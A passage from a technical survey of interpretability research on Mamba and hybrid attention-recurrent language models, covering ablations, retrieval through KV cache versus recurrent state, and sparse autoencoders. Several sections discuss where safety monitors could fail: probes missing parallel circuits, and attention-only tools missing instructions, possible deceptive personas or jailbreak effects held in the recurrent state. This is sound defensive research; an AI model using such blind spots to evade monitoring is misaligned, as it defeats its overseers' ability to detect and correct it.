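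They first looked for specialists, which are units (channels in Mamba-1, heads in Mamba-2) whose step size rises strongly at the opening marker but not at other boundary tokens. They then set the specialists' output gates to zero and measured the rise in loss on the first eight tokens of the text, minus the rise from silencing the same number of random units. The loss is in nats, and a rise of 1 nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

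In Mamba-1, the effect depended on the specialist channels. Silencing them did 3.76 nats more damage than silencing random channels in the 130-million-parameter model, and 2.13 nats more in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. In Pythia, silencing the heads that attend to the opening marker also did more damage than silencing random heads, by 2.22 nats at 1.4 billion parameters and 1.58 nats at 2.8 billion.

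For Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang compared the specialists (set A) with an equally large set of heads that a second probe picked by the strength of their activation (set B). In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the sets have 254 heads each and share only 13. Two random sets of that size, out of the model's 5,120 heads, would share about as many. This table shows the extra loss in nats compared with random heads, on the opening tokens and on predicting newlines:

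| Model and test | Set A | Set B | A without the shared heads | B without the shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, opening tokens | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, opening tokens | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Set B does at least as much damage as set A in every row, so the probe for specialists didn't find the only important heads. This is strong evidence that no single probe finds them all, but the evidence for two independent sets is limited to one case. If each set could produce the effect on its own, both should still matter without the heads they share, and the last two columns show this only for newlines in the larger model. For the opening tokens in the same model, set B's whole effect comes from the 13 shared heads.

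The step size mattered little in Mamba-2. Removing its dependence on the input in set A changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. An increase of 7.3 nats reduces the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 1,500. These changes in loss are not relative to random heads. The signal that identified the heads is therefore not what makes them important. The same was true of the harm signal in Falcon-Mamba's step size in Bosco and Srinivasan's refusal experiment.

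In Mamba-1, by contrast, setting the step size to zero did nearly as much damage on the opening tokens as silencing the output. But this intervention was harsher than the one on Mamba-2, which left a learned constant in place. Replacing the step size with a median value raised Mamba-1's loss on the opening tokens by only 0.30 and 0.39 nats, so the architectures may differ less than the headline figures suggest.

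Setting an output to zero can also make a component seem to carry information about the input when it only supplies a constant that the rest of the model relies on. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set 12 neurons in a small transformer to zero and reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capitals by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly constant. The state-sink heads might behave the same way, which would explain why their output matters so much more than their response to the input. Swapping in their output from other texts would test this.

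The heads matter beyond the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang hid an item in texts of 1,024 tokens and counted a success when the model's average loss on the answer was below 3 nats. Mamba-1 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B both succeeded in 30 of 30 trials. With the specialists silenced, neither model succeeded in any trial, but with a random set silenced, both still succeeded in all 30. In a stricter control, Jiang and Zhang silenced other units whose step-size signal was just as strong overall. This made Mamba-1 fail every time but didn't reduce Mamba-2's success rate. Mamba-1 therefore has more than one set of units that it needs for retrieval, even though its specialists had looked like the simpler case.

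### A circuit or the circuit

Jiang and Zhang suspect that Mamba-2's shared step size is responsible, because it may force a head to respond to several kinds of boundary at once. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, 35% of heads respond to exactly two kinds and only 5% to the opening marker alone. In Pythia, 2 to 12% of heads respond to two kinds, and silencing them changes the loss by no more than 0.16 nats. Grouping Mamba-1's channels at random didn't reproduce Mamba-2's proportions, so coarser units alone can't be the reason. But the models also differ in head size, state size and training data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of the shared step size.

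Shared step sizes can't be the full explanation, because transformers have the same problem. Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer that step's answer ("Simba" in this example). He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among questions where replacing all 12 worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower.

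*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduce a small network's behaviour without error. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B that write the same answer token. In Mamba, Mohan and colleagues scored circuits from sparse autoencoders at 0.72 for how much the model needs them and 0.58 for how well they work alone. Circuits from probes scored 0.55 and 0.42 on the same measures. These scores suggest that the behaviour depends on several circuits working together.

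Silencing a set of heads can show that a model needs them for a task, under that intervention and on those prompts, but it can't rule out that other heads could perform the same function. This matters if a developer tries to remove a dangerous behaviour by disabling the heads that a probe has linked to it, or monitors only those heads. Jiang and Zhang propose a quick check, which is to find a second set with a different kind of probe and then silence the heads that belong to only one of the two sets. If the heads that only the second probe found also matter, the first probe has missed part of the mechanism.

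## How recurrent and attention layers divide retrieval from the context

Even with their state-sink units intact, recurrent models have trouble retrieving exact details from a text, partly because their state has a fixed size. In hybrids, the attention layers do most of the exact retrieval. The recurrent layers' contribution is less clear, and it determines how much of a hybrid's behaviour a tool built for attention can explain.

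### The limit of a fixed-size state

Suppose a model reads a string of ten letters, each either A or B, and then has to repeat it. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such strings. If the model's state has 8 bits, it can take only 2⁸ = 256 values. After the model has read the string, its reply depends only on the state, so two strings that leave the same state get the same reply. The model can therefore repeat at most 256 of the 1,024 strings, or a quarter.

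Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove this for any model with a fixed-size state. If the vocabulary has D tokens, the text is a random string of L tokens and the state can take |S| values, then

share of strings copied wrongly ≥ 1 − |S| / D^L

A recurrent model's state needs about L log₂ D bits to copy even half of all strings of L tokens correctly, where D is the vocabulary size, so the state has to grow in proportion to the text. Adding parameters or improving the update rule doesn't change this. A transformer avoids the limit because its KV cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and producing the token that came next.

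In practice the limit is a long way off. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens. In Qwen3.5-4B, according to Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, the recurrent layers together hold 12.6 million numbers. At 16 bits each, that would be enough for some 13 million tokens. The KV cache adds 16,384 numbers per token and overtakes the state at 768 tokens. (The earlier figure of 64 tokens compared a single recurrent head with a single attention head.)

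Recurrent models fail on far shorter texts than this, because stored items interfere with each other and because training doesn't teach the models to use all their memory. In experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 characters from about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model needed. When the training strings had at most 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings got longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. Pretrained Pythia transformers also beat Mamba models of similar size at looking up numbers in a phone book, even though Mamba predicts ordinary text better, so a model's skill at predicting text is a poor guide to how well it can retrieve.

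### How each architecture solves associative recall

In associative recall, a model reads pairs of keys and values followed by one of the keys, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", and has to give the matching value, 3. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on this task and used activation patching to find out how each architecture solves it. They distinguish two solutions:

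- In induction, an early layer copies information about each key to the position of its value, so the vector at "3" also records that "C" came before it. A later layer searches for that record when "C" appears again.
- In direct retrieval, a single layer puts the answer straight into the vector at the final "C".

To tell them apart, they replaced the relevant key with another token, which makes the question unanswerable. They then restored the original vector at one position after the first layer. If restoring it at the value's position recovers the right answer, the model had stored the association there. The table gives the percentage probability of the right answer for the widest models with 32 key-value pairs in the text. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

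| Architecture | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

The transformer and Based use induction, which works in two stages, while DeltaNet appears to retrieve directly. Mamba also works in two stages but fits both into one layer, though its retrieval first looked direct. Patching the convolution's output showed that in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned something, the first layer's convolution moves the key's information to the next key in the text. The scan then only has to retrieve it. Mamba didn't learn the task at all unless its convolution covered at least two tokens. The indirect object circuit uses its convolution in a similar way. Hidden-attention maps leave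 out the convolution, so they miss the step that ties a key to its value.

A convolution works well here because each value directly follows its key. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task in which related tokens can be further apart, as they are in natural sentences. Mamba was the best architecture on this task. Without its convolution, the widest Mamba model still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%, but it now used two-layer induction, with the association stored at the value. Changing the task and removing one small component changed the mechanism, so a circuit found in one Mamba model may not be the one another model uses.

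### Gather and aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found that large pretrained transformers and recurrent models both use a two-step mechanism for retrieval. In a multiple-choice question, a "gather" head collects each answer option into the option's last token, the newline. At the end of the prompt, an "aggregate" head in a later layer reads these summaries and picks out the right one.

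They found the heads by removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B, starting at the top. Scores on knowledge tests declined steadily, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, held up until they removed layer 17 and then collapsed. They then took the model that ended at layer 17 and kept only one head in each of its last two layers. This model scored 66% on MMLU, and removing either head reduced that to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, without affecting scores on the knowledge tests. Removing a head does less damage to the full model, whose score on a lookup task with 20 pairs fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

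Recurrent models have heads in the same two roles, but they focus less sharply and also pick up neighbouring tokens. The pruned Llama needed one aggregate head to reach 98% of its MMLU score. Llamba, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama, needed two to reach 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%. In another experiment, Bick and colleagues assembled a Llamba from layers that had each been trained separately to imitate the matching Llama layer. It scored 33% on MMLU. Substituting Llama's layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and substituting only one head from that layer raised it to 44%. Substituting most other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

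In a hybrid model, attention layers take over the second step, aggregation. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B from aggregating, the model's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, even though all its Mamba-2 layers still worked. Its knowledge score stayed at about 70%.

Bick and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues found different mechanisms in the two architectures, and they attribute the difference to that study's shallow models and artificial tasks. The experiments on Mamba's convolution reduce the disagreement between the two studies. Both describe a local step that links pieces of text and a long-range step that retrieves them, and they differ mainly on whether the two steps happen in separate layers.

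### Removing one kind of layer

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested how much retrieval a hybrid model can do without attention, using RecurrentGemma with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Jamba-Mini-1.6. The models had to find a sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of other text. When they set the output of every attention head to zero, accuracy was 0% in all three models. Repeating the text and the question, a prompt format designed to help recurrent models, didn't restore accuracy.

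Michalak and Abreu also report that about 15% of the heads, those with the most concentrated attention, are enough for near-perfect retrieval. That share is doubtful, because they report elsewhere that Jamba's accuracy declines with fewer than 27 of 32 heads per layer and drops to zero with six. Without any attention, Jamba lost about 42 points on MMLU but only 6.6 on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, so removing attention hadn't simply broken the model. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, but their experiment supports only the weaker claim that these models can't retrieve without it. Retrieval may still need something from the recurrent layers.

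Removing the recurrent layers does more general damage. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found that removing the 6 attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.6 to 625, while removing the 18 recurrent layers raised it to 268,337. However, 18 layers are three quarters of the model, and removing 18 random layers raised perplexity even more, to an average of about 1.7 million. Removing 6 random layers gave an average of 41,154, but one of the five trials accounts for nearly all of that because it happened to remove the first layer. The other four averaged 350, less than the 625 for the attention layers.

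Falcon-H1-0.5B allows a fairer comparison because every block contains both kinds of layer. Its perplexity rose by a factor of 53 without the Mamba-2 parts and by a factor of 3.2 without attention.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) tested whether Qwen3.5-9B could retrieve one entry from a dictionary of eight. Setting the recurrent output of the first three layers to zero reduced accuracy from 100% to about zero. Replacing that output with a fixed linear map, applied to each token separately, restored accuracy to 100%. For this task, then, the three layers only convert each token into a form that later layers can use. If an experiment removes all recurrent layers at once, its results can't show whether accuracy fell because the model lost this conversion or because it lost memory.

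### Separating the two memories

Afendulev and colleagues left every layer working and changed only what it had stored:

1. They ran the model on a context, such as a small dictionary or an instruction to answer only in French, and saved the KV cache and the recurrent state.
2. They kept both, only the cache or only the state.
3. They ran the model on a question, which was the same in every condition.

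These are the scores in per cent:

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, both | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B, both | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a dictionary entry | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| Name the item at a list position | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Answer in the requested language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Keep up a persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

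Exact retrieval depends only on the cache, while language and persona depend mainly on the state. The state running out of capacity can't explain the zero scores, since the dictionaries had at most 30 entries and some lists had only four items.

In one example, the context tells the model to answer only in French. With the cache alone, the model replies to a greeting in English, but it correctly says "French" when asked which language it should use. With the state alone, it replies "Bonjour!" and gives the language as "Français". So the cache is enough to report the instruction but not to follow it. In a test with 20 languages, Qwen3.5-9B fitted this pattern closely, giving the language's English name in 90% of cases with the cache alone and its native name in 95% with the state alone. Falcon-H1-3B fitted it poorly, giving the native name in only 10% of cases with the state alone.

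Clearing one memory puts the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, and this might cause some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also ran a state-swap test, in which both memories came from ordinary text. They prepared two contexts with different dictionaries and language instructions, then combined the cache from context A with the recurrent state from context B. Both models gave the value from A in the language that B's instruction specified in at least 99% of cases. However, the attention layers were active while the recurrent state formed, so they may have helped write the language instruction into it.

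The state holds some information about content, but not the exact wording. After a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only the state wrongly confirmed 87% of the time that a closely associated word like "sleep" had been on the list. The rate was 10% for unrelated words. With only the cache, both rates were zero. The state also led models to accept "sunlight" as a listed word after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight".

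Seven more models, with up to 48 billion parameters, also fail to retrieve from the state, apart from a score of 2% on one task in Falcon-H1-34B. In that model, the division is less clear for language-following and persona. Language-following was 41% through the state and 25% through the cache, but persona survived better through the cache (33%) than through the state (18%).

The split is also less extreme for questions about real documents. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B with each of the same two routes blocked in turn. Accuracy was 30.2% with both routes open, 20.2% with attention alone and 5.1% with the state alone, though some of that 5.1% may come from guessing. The state mattered more when the model had to infer the answer. Attention alone preserved 63% of the full accuracy on questions whose answer appears word for word in the text, and 46% on the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning raised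 accuracy to 34.6% with both routes open and 25.0% with attention alone, but accuracy with the state alone barely changed, at 5.0%. Training that sometimes blocked attention to the earlier text increased the use of the state, so the division partly depends on training.

Shin found a similar division by storing each memory with fewer bits. Rounding the recurrent state to 4 bits didn't affect the search for a hidden sentence, but rounding the KV cache to 2 bits did. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, rounding the state to 8 bits reduced Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 60.0% to 34.5%, while a 4-bit cache left it at 59.5%. This suggests that the state also supports reasoning. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model rewrites the state at every token, so rounding errors can build up over a long solution, while errors in the cache don't change. When Shin carried each rounding error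 forward and added it back at the next step, accuracy returned to 60.0%.

### How recurrent layers prepare the lookup

Attention can look up an entry only if the current token's vector encodes which entry to look for. In Qwen3.5-9B, Zeng and colleagues traced this information to the three recurrent layers just before attention layer 19, where retrieval first appears. They took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied these layers' output at the last token from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. No other block of recurrent layers had this effect. Copying the recurrent state of these three layers also redirected the lookup.

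Removing the block's output nearly stopped layer 19 from attending to the right entry (its weight there fell from 0.83 to 0.06), but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers made up for it. The block can determine what the model retrieves, but this large model doesn't depend on it. However, the accuracy of a Granite 4.0 model with 1 billion parameters fell to zero without the corresponding block.

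These results are compatible with the clean split that Afendulev and colleagues found. They cleared only what the recurrent state had stored from the context, so the recurrent layers still processed the question and could prepare the lookup from it.

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, followed a lookup that takes two steps. In one story, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, so a model that has to say where the ball is must first work out "Alice". They copied the vector at the last token of this story, layer by layer, into a second story with different facts. Each explanation of what the vector carries predicts a different answer:

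- "Office" means that it already carries the first story's answer.
- "Garden" means that it carries the name Alice, because Alice is in the garden in the second story.
- "Kitchen" means that it carries only the position of the fact in the list, because the second story has Bob's kitchen in that position.
- "Hall" is where Carol is. No explanation predicts it, so it serves as a baseline.

These tests covered twelve models: five hybrids with separate attention and recurrent layers, two with both in every block, and five transformers. In every model, the effect of the name was greatest just before one layer that contains attention, then fell across that layer while the effect of the first story's answer rose. The vector also carried some information about position. When the name and the position pointed to different places in Nemotron-H, the name's place ranked first among seven candidates in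 39% of cases, compared with 14% by chance.

In Nemotron-H, attention layers make up only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens, but they account for 95% of the conversion from name to answer when the task uses arbitrary codes and numbers, and 86% when it uses people and places. Recurrent layers carry the name to the point where attention uses it. When Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with outputs from a story about Bob, part of the lookup moved to Bob's place.

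They also found that a linear probe could still read the name after the conversion. In three of the hybrids, the probe could read the name even though the remaining layers could no longer use it to find an answer.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

In these hybrids, several recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. To test whether these late layers can retrieve anything themselves, Kale and colleagues changed only the layers' memories at the final token. The story still had Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen. The replacement memories came from a text with the same two facts in one run, and from a text with the two places swapped in the other. If the late layers look up Alice in their own memory, the model should favour "kitchen" in the second run.

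It did so in four of seven hybrids, where the exchange multiplied the odds of "kitchen" by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, and exchanging two places unrelated to the question changed the odds in that model by a factor of only 1.06. The top answer usually stayed the same because attention had already put "garden" far ahead. For example, if "garden" had been 20 times as likely as "kitchen", a factor of 2.7 would still leave it about 7 times as likely.

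This seems to conflict with the score of zero that Afendulev and colleagues found for retrieval through the state. The way the two teams measured success explains only part of the difference. Afendulev and colleagues counted only correct answers, so a shift in the odds that left the top answer unchanged would have scored zero. But they had also cleared the cache, so attention couldn't supply a competing answer from the context. In the closest equivalent test, Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token. The share of stories in which the place from the exchanged memory was the top answer then rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points in Nemotron 3 Nano, the model with the weakest effect.

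The results depend on the model tested. The two teams' retrieval tests have no model in common, and three of Kale and colleagues' seven hybrids showed no effect. One of the three is RecurrentGemma, whose state is a vector rather than a matrix and so can't serve as a lookup table in the same way. But the other two have Mamba-2 layers, and one of them is the parent of a smaller model that did show an effect, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the outcome.

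The task also matters, since Nemotron-H showed no effect when the values were numbers instead of places. Afendulev and colleagues used short, unrelated strings, which may also be hard to retrieve from the state. Clearing the cache may also have contributed, because it changes what the attention layers pass on to later recurrent layers, which could distort the lookup. Running the cache-clearing test on Nemotron-H with places as values, and recording the odds as well as the answers, would separate these explanations. Until then, the safest reading is that the recurrent state in hybrids can hold retrievable facts, but attention usually determines the answer.

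### What a tool that reads only attention would miss

An attention map or a probe on the KV cache could find an instruction such as "answer only in French" and show when the model looks it up, but not whether the model will follow it, because that depends mainly on the recurrent state. To monitor how a hybrid will respond, a tool also has to cover the recurrent state or the residual stream, which the state affects as the model writes its reply. In Qwen3.5-4B, language and persona carried over fully only when the state of all the recurrent layers was present, so covering only the lower half of those layers wouldn't be enough.

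These tests used harmless examples, such as languages and pirate or wizard personas. Nobody has used them to find out whether the state also carries a deceptive persona or the effect of a jailbreak. In the refusal experiments on Zamba2, a detector worked at the attention layers and failed at the Mamba layers, which suggests that results from one kind of layer may not hold for the other.

Testing this requires care because, as Afendulev and colleagues found, many public implementations of hybrid models ignore a restored recurrent state if the next input has more than one token. The layer starts again from zero without giving an error. A test of factual recall could still succeed because the KV cache is intact, even though the model has lost the instructions about how to respond. A researcher could also wrongly conclude that the state contains nothing. Afendulev and colleagues recommend comparing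 the model's output scores with the restored state and with an empty one. In one model, the scores were identical until they fed in the question one token at a time, after which the largest difference was 12.1.

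## Decomposing layer outputs and recurrent state into features

The state-swap experiments could test for a reply language or a persona because the researchers had put it in the prompt. Finding a property that nobody thought to look for requires a method that generates candidate properties. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders do this for transformers, and researchers have adapted both to recurrent models.

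### What an SAE and a transcoder compute

An SAE takes in an activation vector x, computes an activation for each feature in its dictionary and gives back an approximation of x:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The vector e_i detects feature i, b_i is an offset, and d_i is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training aims for a small reconstruction error with few active features. Some SAEs limit the active features by penalising the total activation, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) can be written as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. A sparse code uses only the third. Researchers hope that each dictionary direction stands for something a person can name.

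A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation in a readable form, whereas an SAE only identifies the features in a vector.

Like probes and lenses, SAEs work on a recurrent model's residual stream without changes. *Qwen-Scope* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs for every layer of four Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters and up to 131,072 features per layer, but its steering examples use the older Qwen3 transformers. The "sparse autoencoder" that Mohan and colleagues trained on Mamba compresses 768 numbers into 230, so it summarizes the activations rather than expanding them into a large dictionary.

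### Features that Mamba shares with a transformer

If both architectures learn the same features, much of what researchers know about transformer features should carry over. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160M and a Mamba with 130 million parameters, which use the same tokens and learned from the same text. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, and ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature they then searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activations correlated with it most strongly:

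ρ_i = max_j corr(f_i in Pythia, f_j in Mamba)

A score of 1 means that the two features rise and fall together across the whole text. Even two copies of one architecture don't match perfectly, so the study included controls:

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia and a second Pythia with another random seed | 0.76 |
| Two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
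| Individual neurons of Pythia and Mamba, without SAEs | close to 0 |

By this measure, changing the architecture lowers the score by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture from a different starting point. Matches tend to occur at the same relative depth. For instance, layer 5 of Pythia matches layers around 10 in Mamba. Repeating the comparison with RWKV gave slightly lower scores but the same overall pattern.

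The comparison slightly overstates how well Mamba's features match Pythia's. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match as in the comparison between two Pythia models, and a larger pool can only raise the best correlation.

For safety, it matters more which features match. Wang and colleagues found that the pairs with correlations near 1 are mostly simple features, such as those for a single word, a punctuation mark or a digit. Any two models that have a feature for the token "the" will agree on when it fires. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features below 0.2 were impossible to interpret. A feature for deception would presumably be among the complex ones, so the average correlation of 0.74 is weak evidence of how well it would match.

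A later study, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026), reports much stronger agreement, but its evidence is much weaker. It compared the same size of Mamba with Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens. The score for each pair of features is the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one fires. The study counts 99.98% of Mamba's features as "aligned" with a Pythia feature, but the scores all lie between 0.23 and 0.41, and the alignment threshold of 0.35 comes from that same range. Two features that each fire on 100 tokens would count as aligned if they shared 52 of them.

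The comparison also lacks a baseline for chance overlap. If a Mamba feature fires on 40% of all tokens, an unrelated Pythia feature that fires on every token overlaps with it by 0.4. Scores this close together could mean that many features fire too often to be informative. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and the difference in size between the two dictionaries.

### Induction, one token late

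Similar features can still belong to different circuits. Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba completes a repeated pair, predicting B after "A B … A". A transformer stores the link between A and B at B's position.

In Mamba, the important step takes place in layer 17. Replacing the scan's input at B with its value from a sequence that had another token in B's place changed B's score by at most 0.01. Replacing the input at the next token lowered the score by 9 to 17 logits. The convolution causes this shift by blending A and B into the scan's input at the following token, where the scan stores the pair. In "Harry Potter said", the link between the two names would enter the state at "said".

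In Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's indirect object circuit, the names also enter the recurrent state one position late, and Wang and colleagues saw the same delay when they tested their own Mamba model on that task. A tool that reads what the model writes to its state at a suspicious token may therefore be reading one token too early.

### MambaCoders

In a transformer, the MLP makes an easy target for a transcoder because its output at a token depends only on the vector at that token. Mamba has no MLP to imitate, and its block multiplies the scan's output by the gate, so the result doesn't split into a separate term for each. Ruggeri (2026), in *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, therefore trains the transcoder to imitate the whole block:

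MC_l(x_l) ≈ MambaBlock_l(x_l)

The MambaCoder receives less information than the block it stands in for. Its only input is the stream at the current token, while the block also draws on earlier tokens through its convolution and its state. In the bottom layer, the stream holds only the current token's embedding, so the MambaCoder has no information about the earlier text. Ruggeri raises a related problem for the last layer, where a feature doesn't show whether its information came from the current token or an earlier one, but considers it minor because most information moves between tokens in earlier layers.

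To trace a circuit, the method uses two formulas. The first connects features in different layers at the same token. Feature j contributes its activation z_j times the overlap between what it adds and what the later feature i detects:

attribution(j → i) = z_j (d_j · e_i)

The second leads back to earlier tokens. It bypasses the MambaCoder and uses the weights from the unrolled recurrence, with each of Mamba's channels treated as a separate head:

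attribution(channel c, token s → i) = (weight of s on t in channel c) × x_s[c] × e_i[c]

Like the hidden-attention maps, this second formula leaves out the convolution and the gate. Ruggeri treats both as simple multipliers, each equal to the activation after the operation divided by the activation before it, and calls this a "brute approximation". It works for the gate, which does multiply each channel by a number, but it can be badly wrong for the convolution. Suppose a channel holds 0.1 at the current token and 2.0 after the convolution, because the previous token contributed 1.9. The method then multiplies the current token's share by 20 and attributes nothing to the previous token. On the induction task, where the convolution links the two tokens of a pair, a trace made this way would point to the wrong token.

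The worked example uses a four-layer Mamba trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After "I'm so", the model predicts words like "excited". After "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", it predicts "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 activates strongly. Artificially activating this feature after "I'm so" alone also changes the top prediction to "hungry", and doing so in stories that begin with "Once upon a time" turns them to dinners and baking. Tracing the feature backward leads to channel 920 in layer 0, and then to the word "eat".

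These interventions show that the feature affects the model's output. They don't test the path, which would require cutting the link from "eat" through channel 920 and checking whether the feature still fires. The example shows that the method can produce a plausible circuit in a tiny model, and Ruggeri presents it as a proof of concept.

### Dictionary items shaped like a write

Stream SAEs and MambaCoders both describe vectors, whereas a Gated DeltaNet head writes a key-value pair into its state as a matrix. A feature from an ordinary SAE could replace the value, but it has no key, so nothing determines which queries would retrieve it.

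One could flatten the state into a list of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary SAE on that. Folded back into a matrix, an item from its dictionary would usually mix many key-value pairs. Young designed WriteSAE so that each item, which he calls an atom, is a single pair:

atom_i = v_i w_iᵀ

Here w_i acts as the key and v_i as the value. A matrix of this form has rank 1, like the model's own write, and takes 256 numbers to specify. Young trained dictionaries of 2,048 atoms on the states of individual heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B, with at most 32 atoms active at once. In the head he studied most closely, in layer 9, only 316 atoms were ever active on the validation text.

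The main experiment tests whether an atom can do the job of a write:

1. At a given token, find the atom that the SAE activates most strongly.
2. Remove the model's own write and insert this atom, scaled by its activation.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure how far its predictions move from the original ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats).
4. Repeat the run with the write simply deleted, and again with a random atom at the same scale.

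The table gives the median change in the predictions, so lower is better, and the share of positions at which the atom did less damage than deletion:

| Model and layer | Positions | Atom | Write deleted | Random atom | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
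| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

The atom beat deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions across the three Qwen layers. The result held in all 15 usable heads of layer 9, where the rate ranged from 83% to 93%.

Doing better than deletion is a weak test, though. In layer 1, the median change in predictions with the atom is still 73% of the change from deleting the write, and in Mamba-2 it is 60%. The atom removes most of the damage only in layer 9. The effect sizes in that layer are also hard to reconcile. Deleting one write changes the predictions by a median of 1.09 nats, but when Young deleted the same head's write wherever any of a large class of atoms fired, the loss rose by only 0.005 bits per token.

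The success in Qwen also does not depend on training the atoms as key-value pairs. Young also trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and kept only the strongest rank-1 part of its reconstruction. This beat deletion in 91.4% of cases in layer 9, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE. On Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better, at 82.9% compared with 76.3%.

### Predicting the effect on a token's score

Young also derives a formula for what happens to the model's output when someone adds an atom to the state at token s and the layer reads the state at a later token t:

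change in logit ≈ G × ⟨w_i, q_t⟩ × ⟨v_i, u⟩, with G = α_(s+1) α_(s+2) … α_t

The angle brackets are inner products, q_t is the query at token t, and u is the output embedding of the token whose score one wants to predict, mapped back to the dimensions of the head. The derivation compares a run that contains the added atom with one that doesn't:

- The layer's later writes are the same in both runs, so they cancel out of the difference.
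- At each later token, the forget gate α shrinks what remains of the atom. G is the product of these gates.
- The query retrieves the atom's value v_i in proportion to its match with the atom's key w_i.
- The overlap between that value and u gives the change in the token's score.

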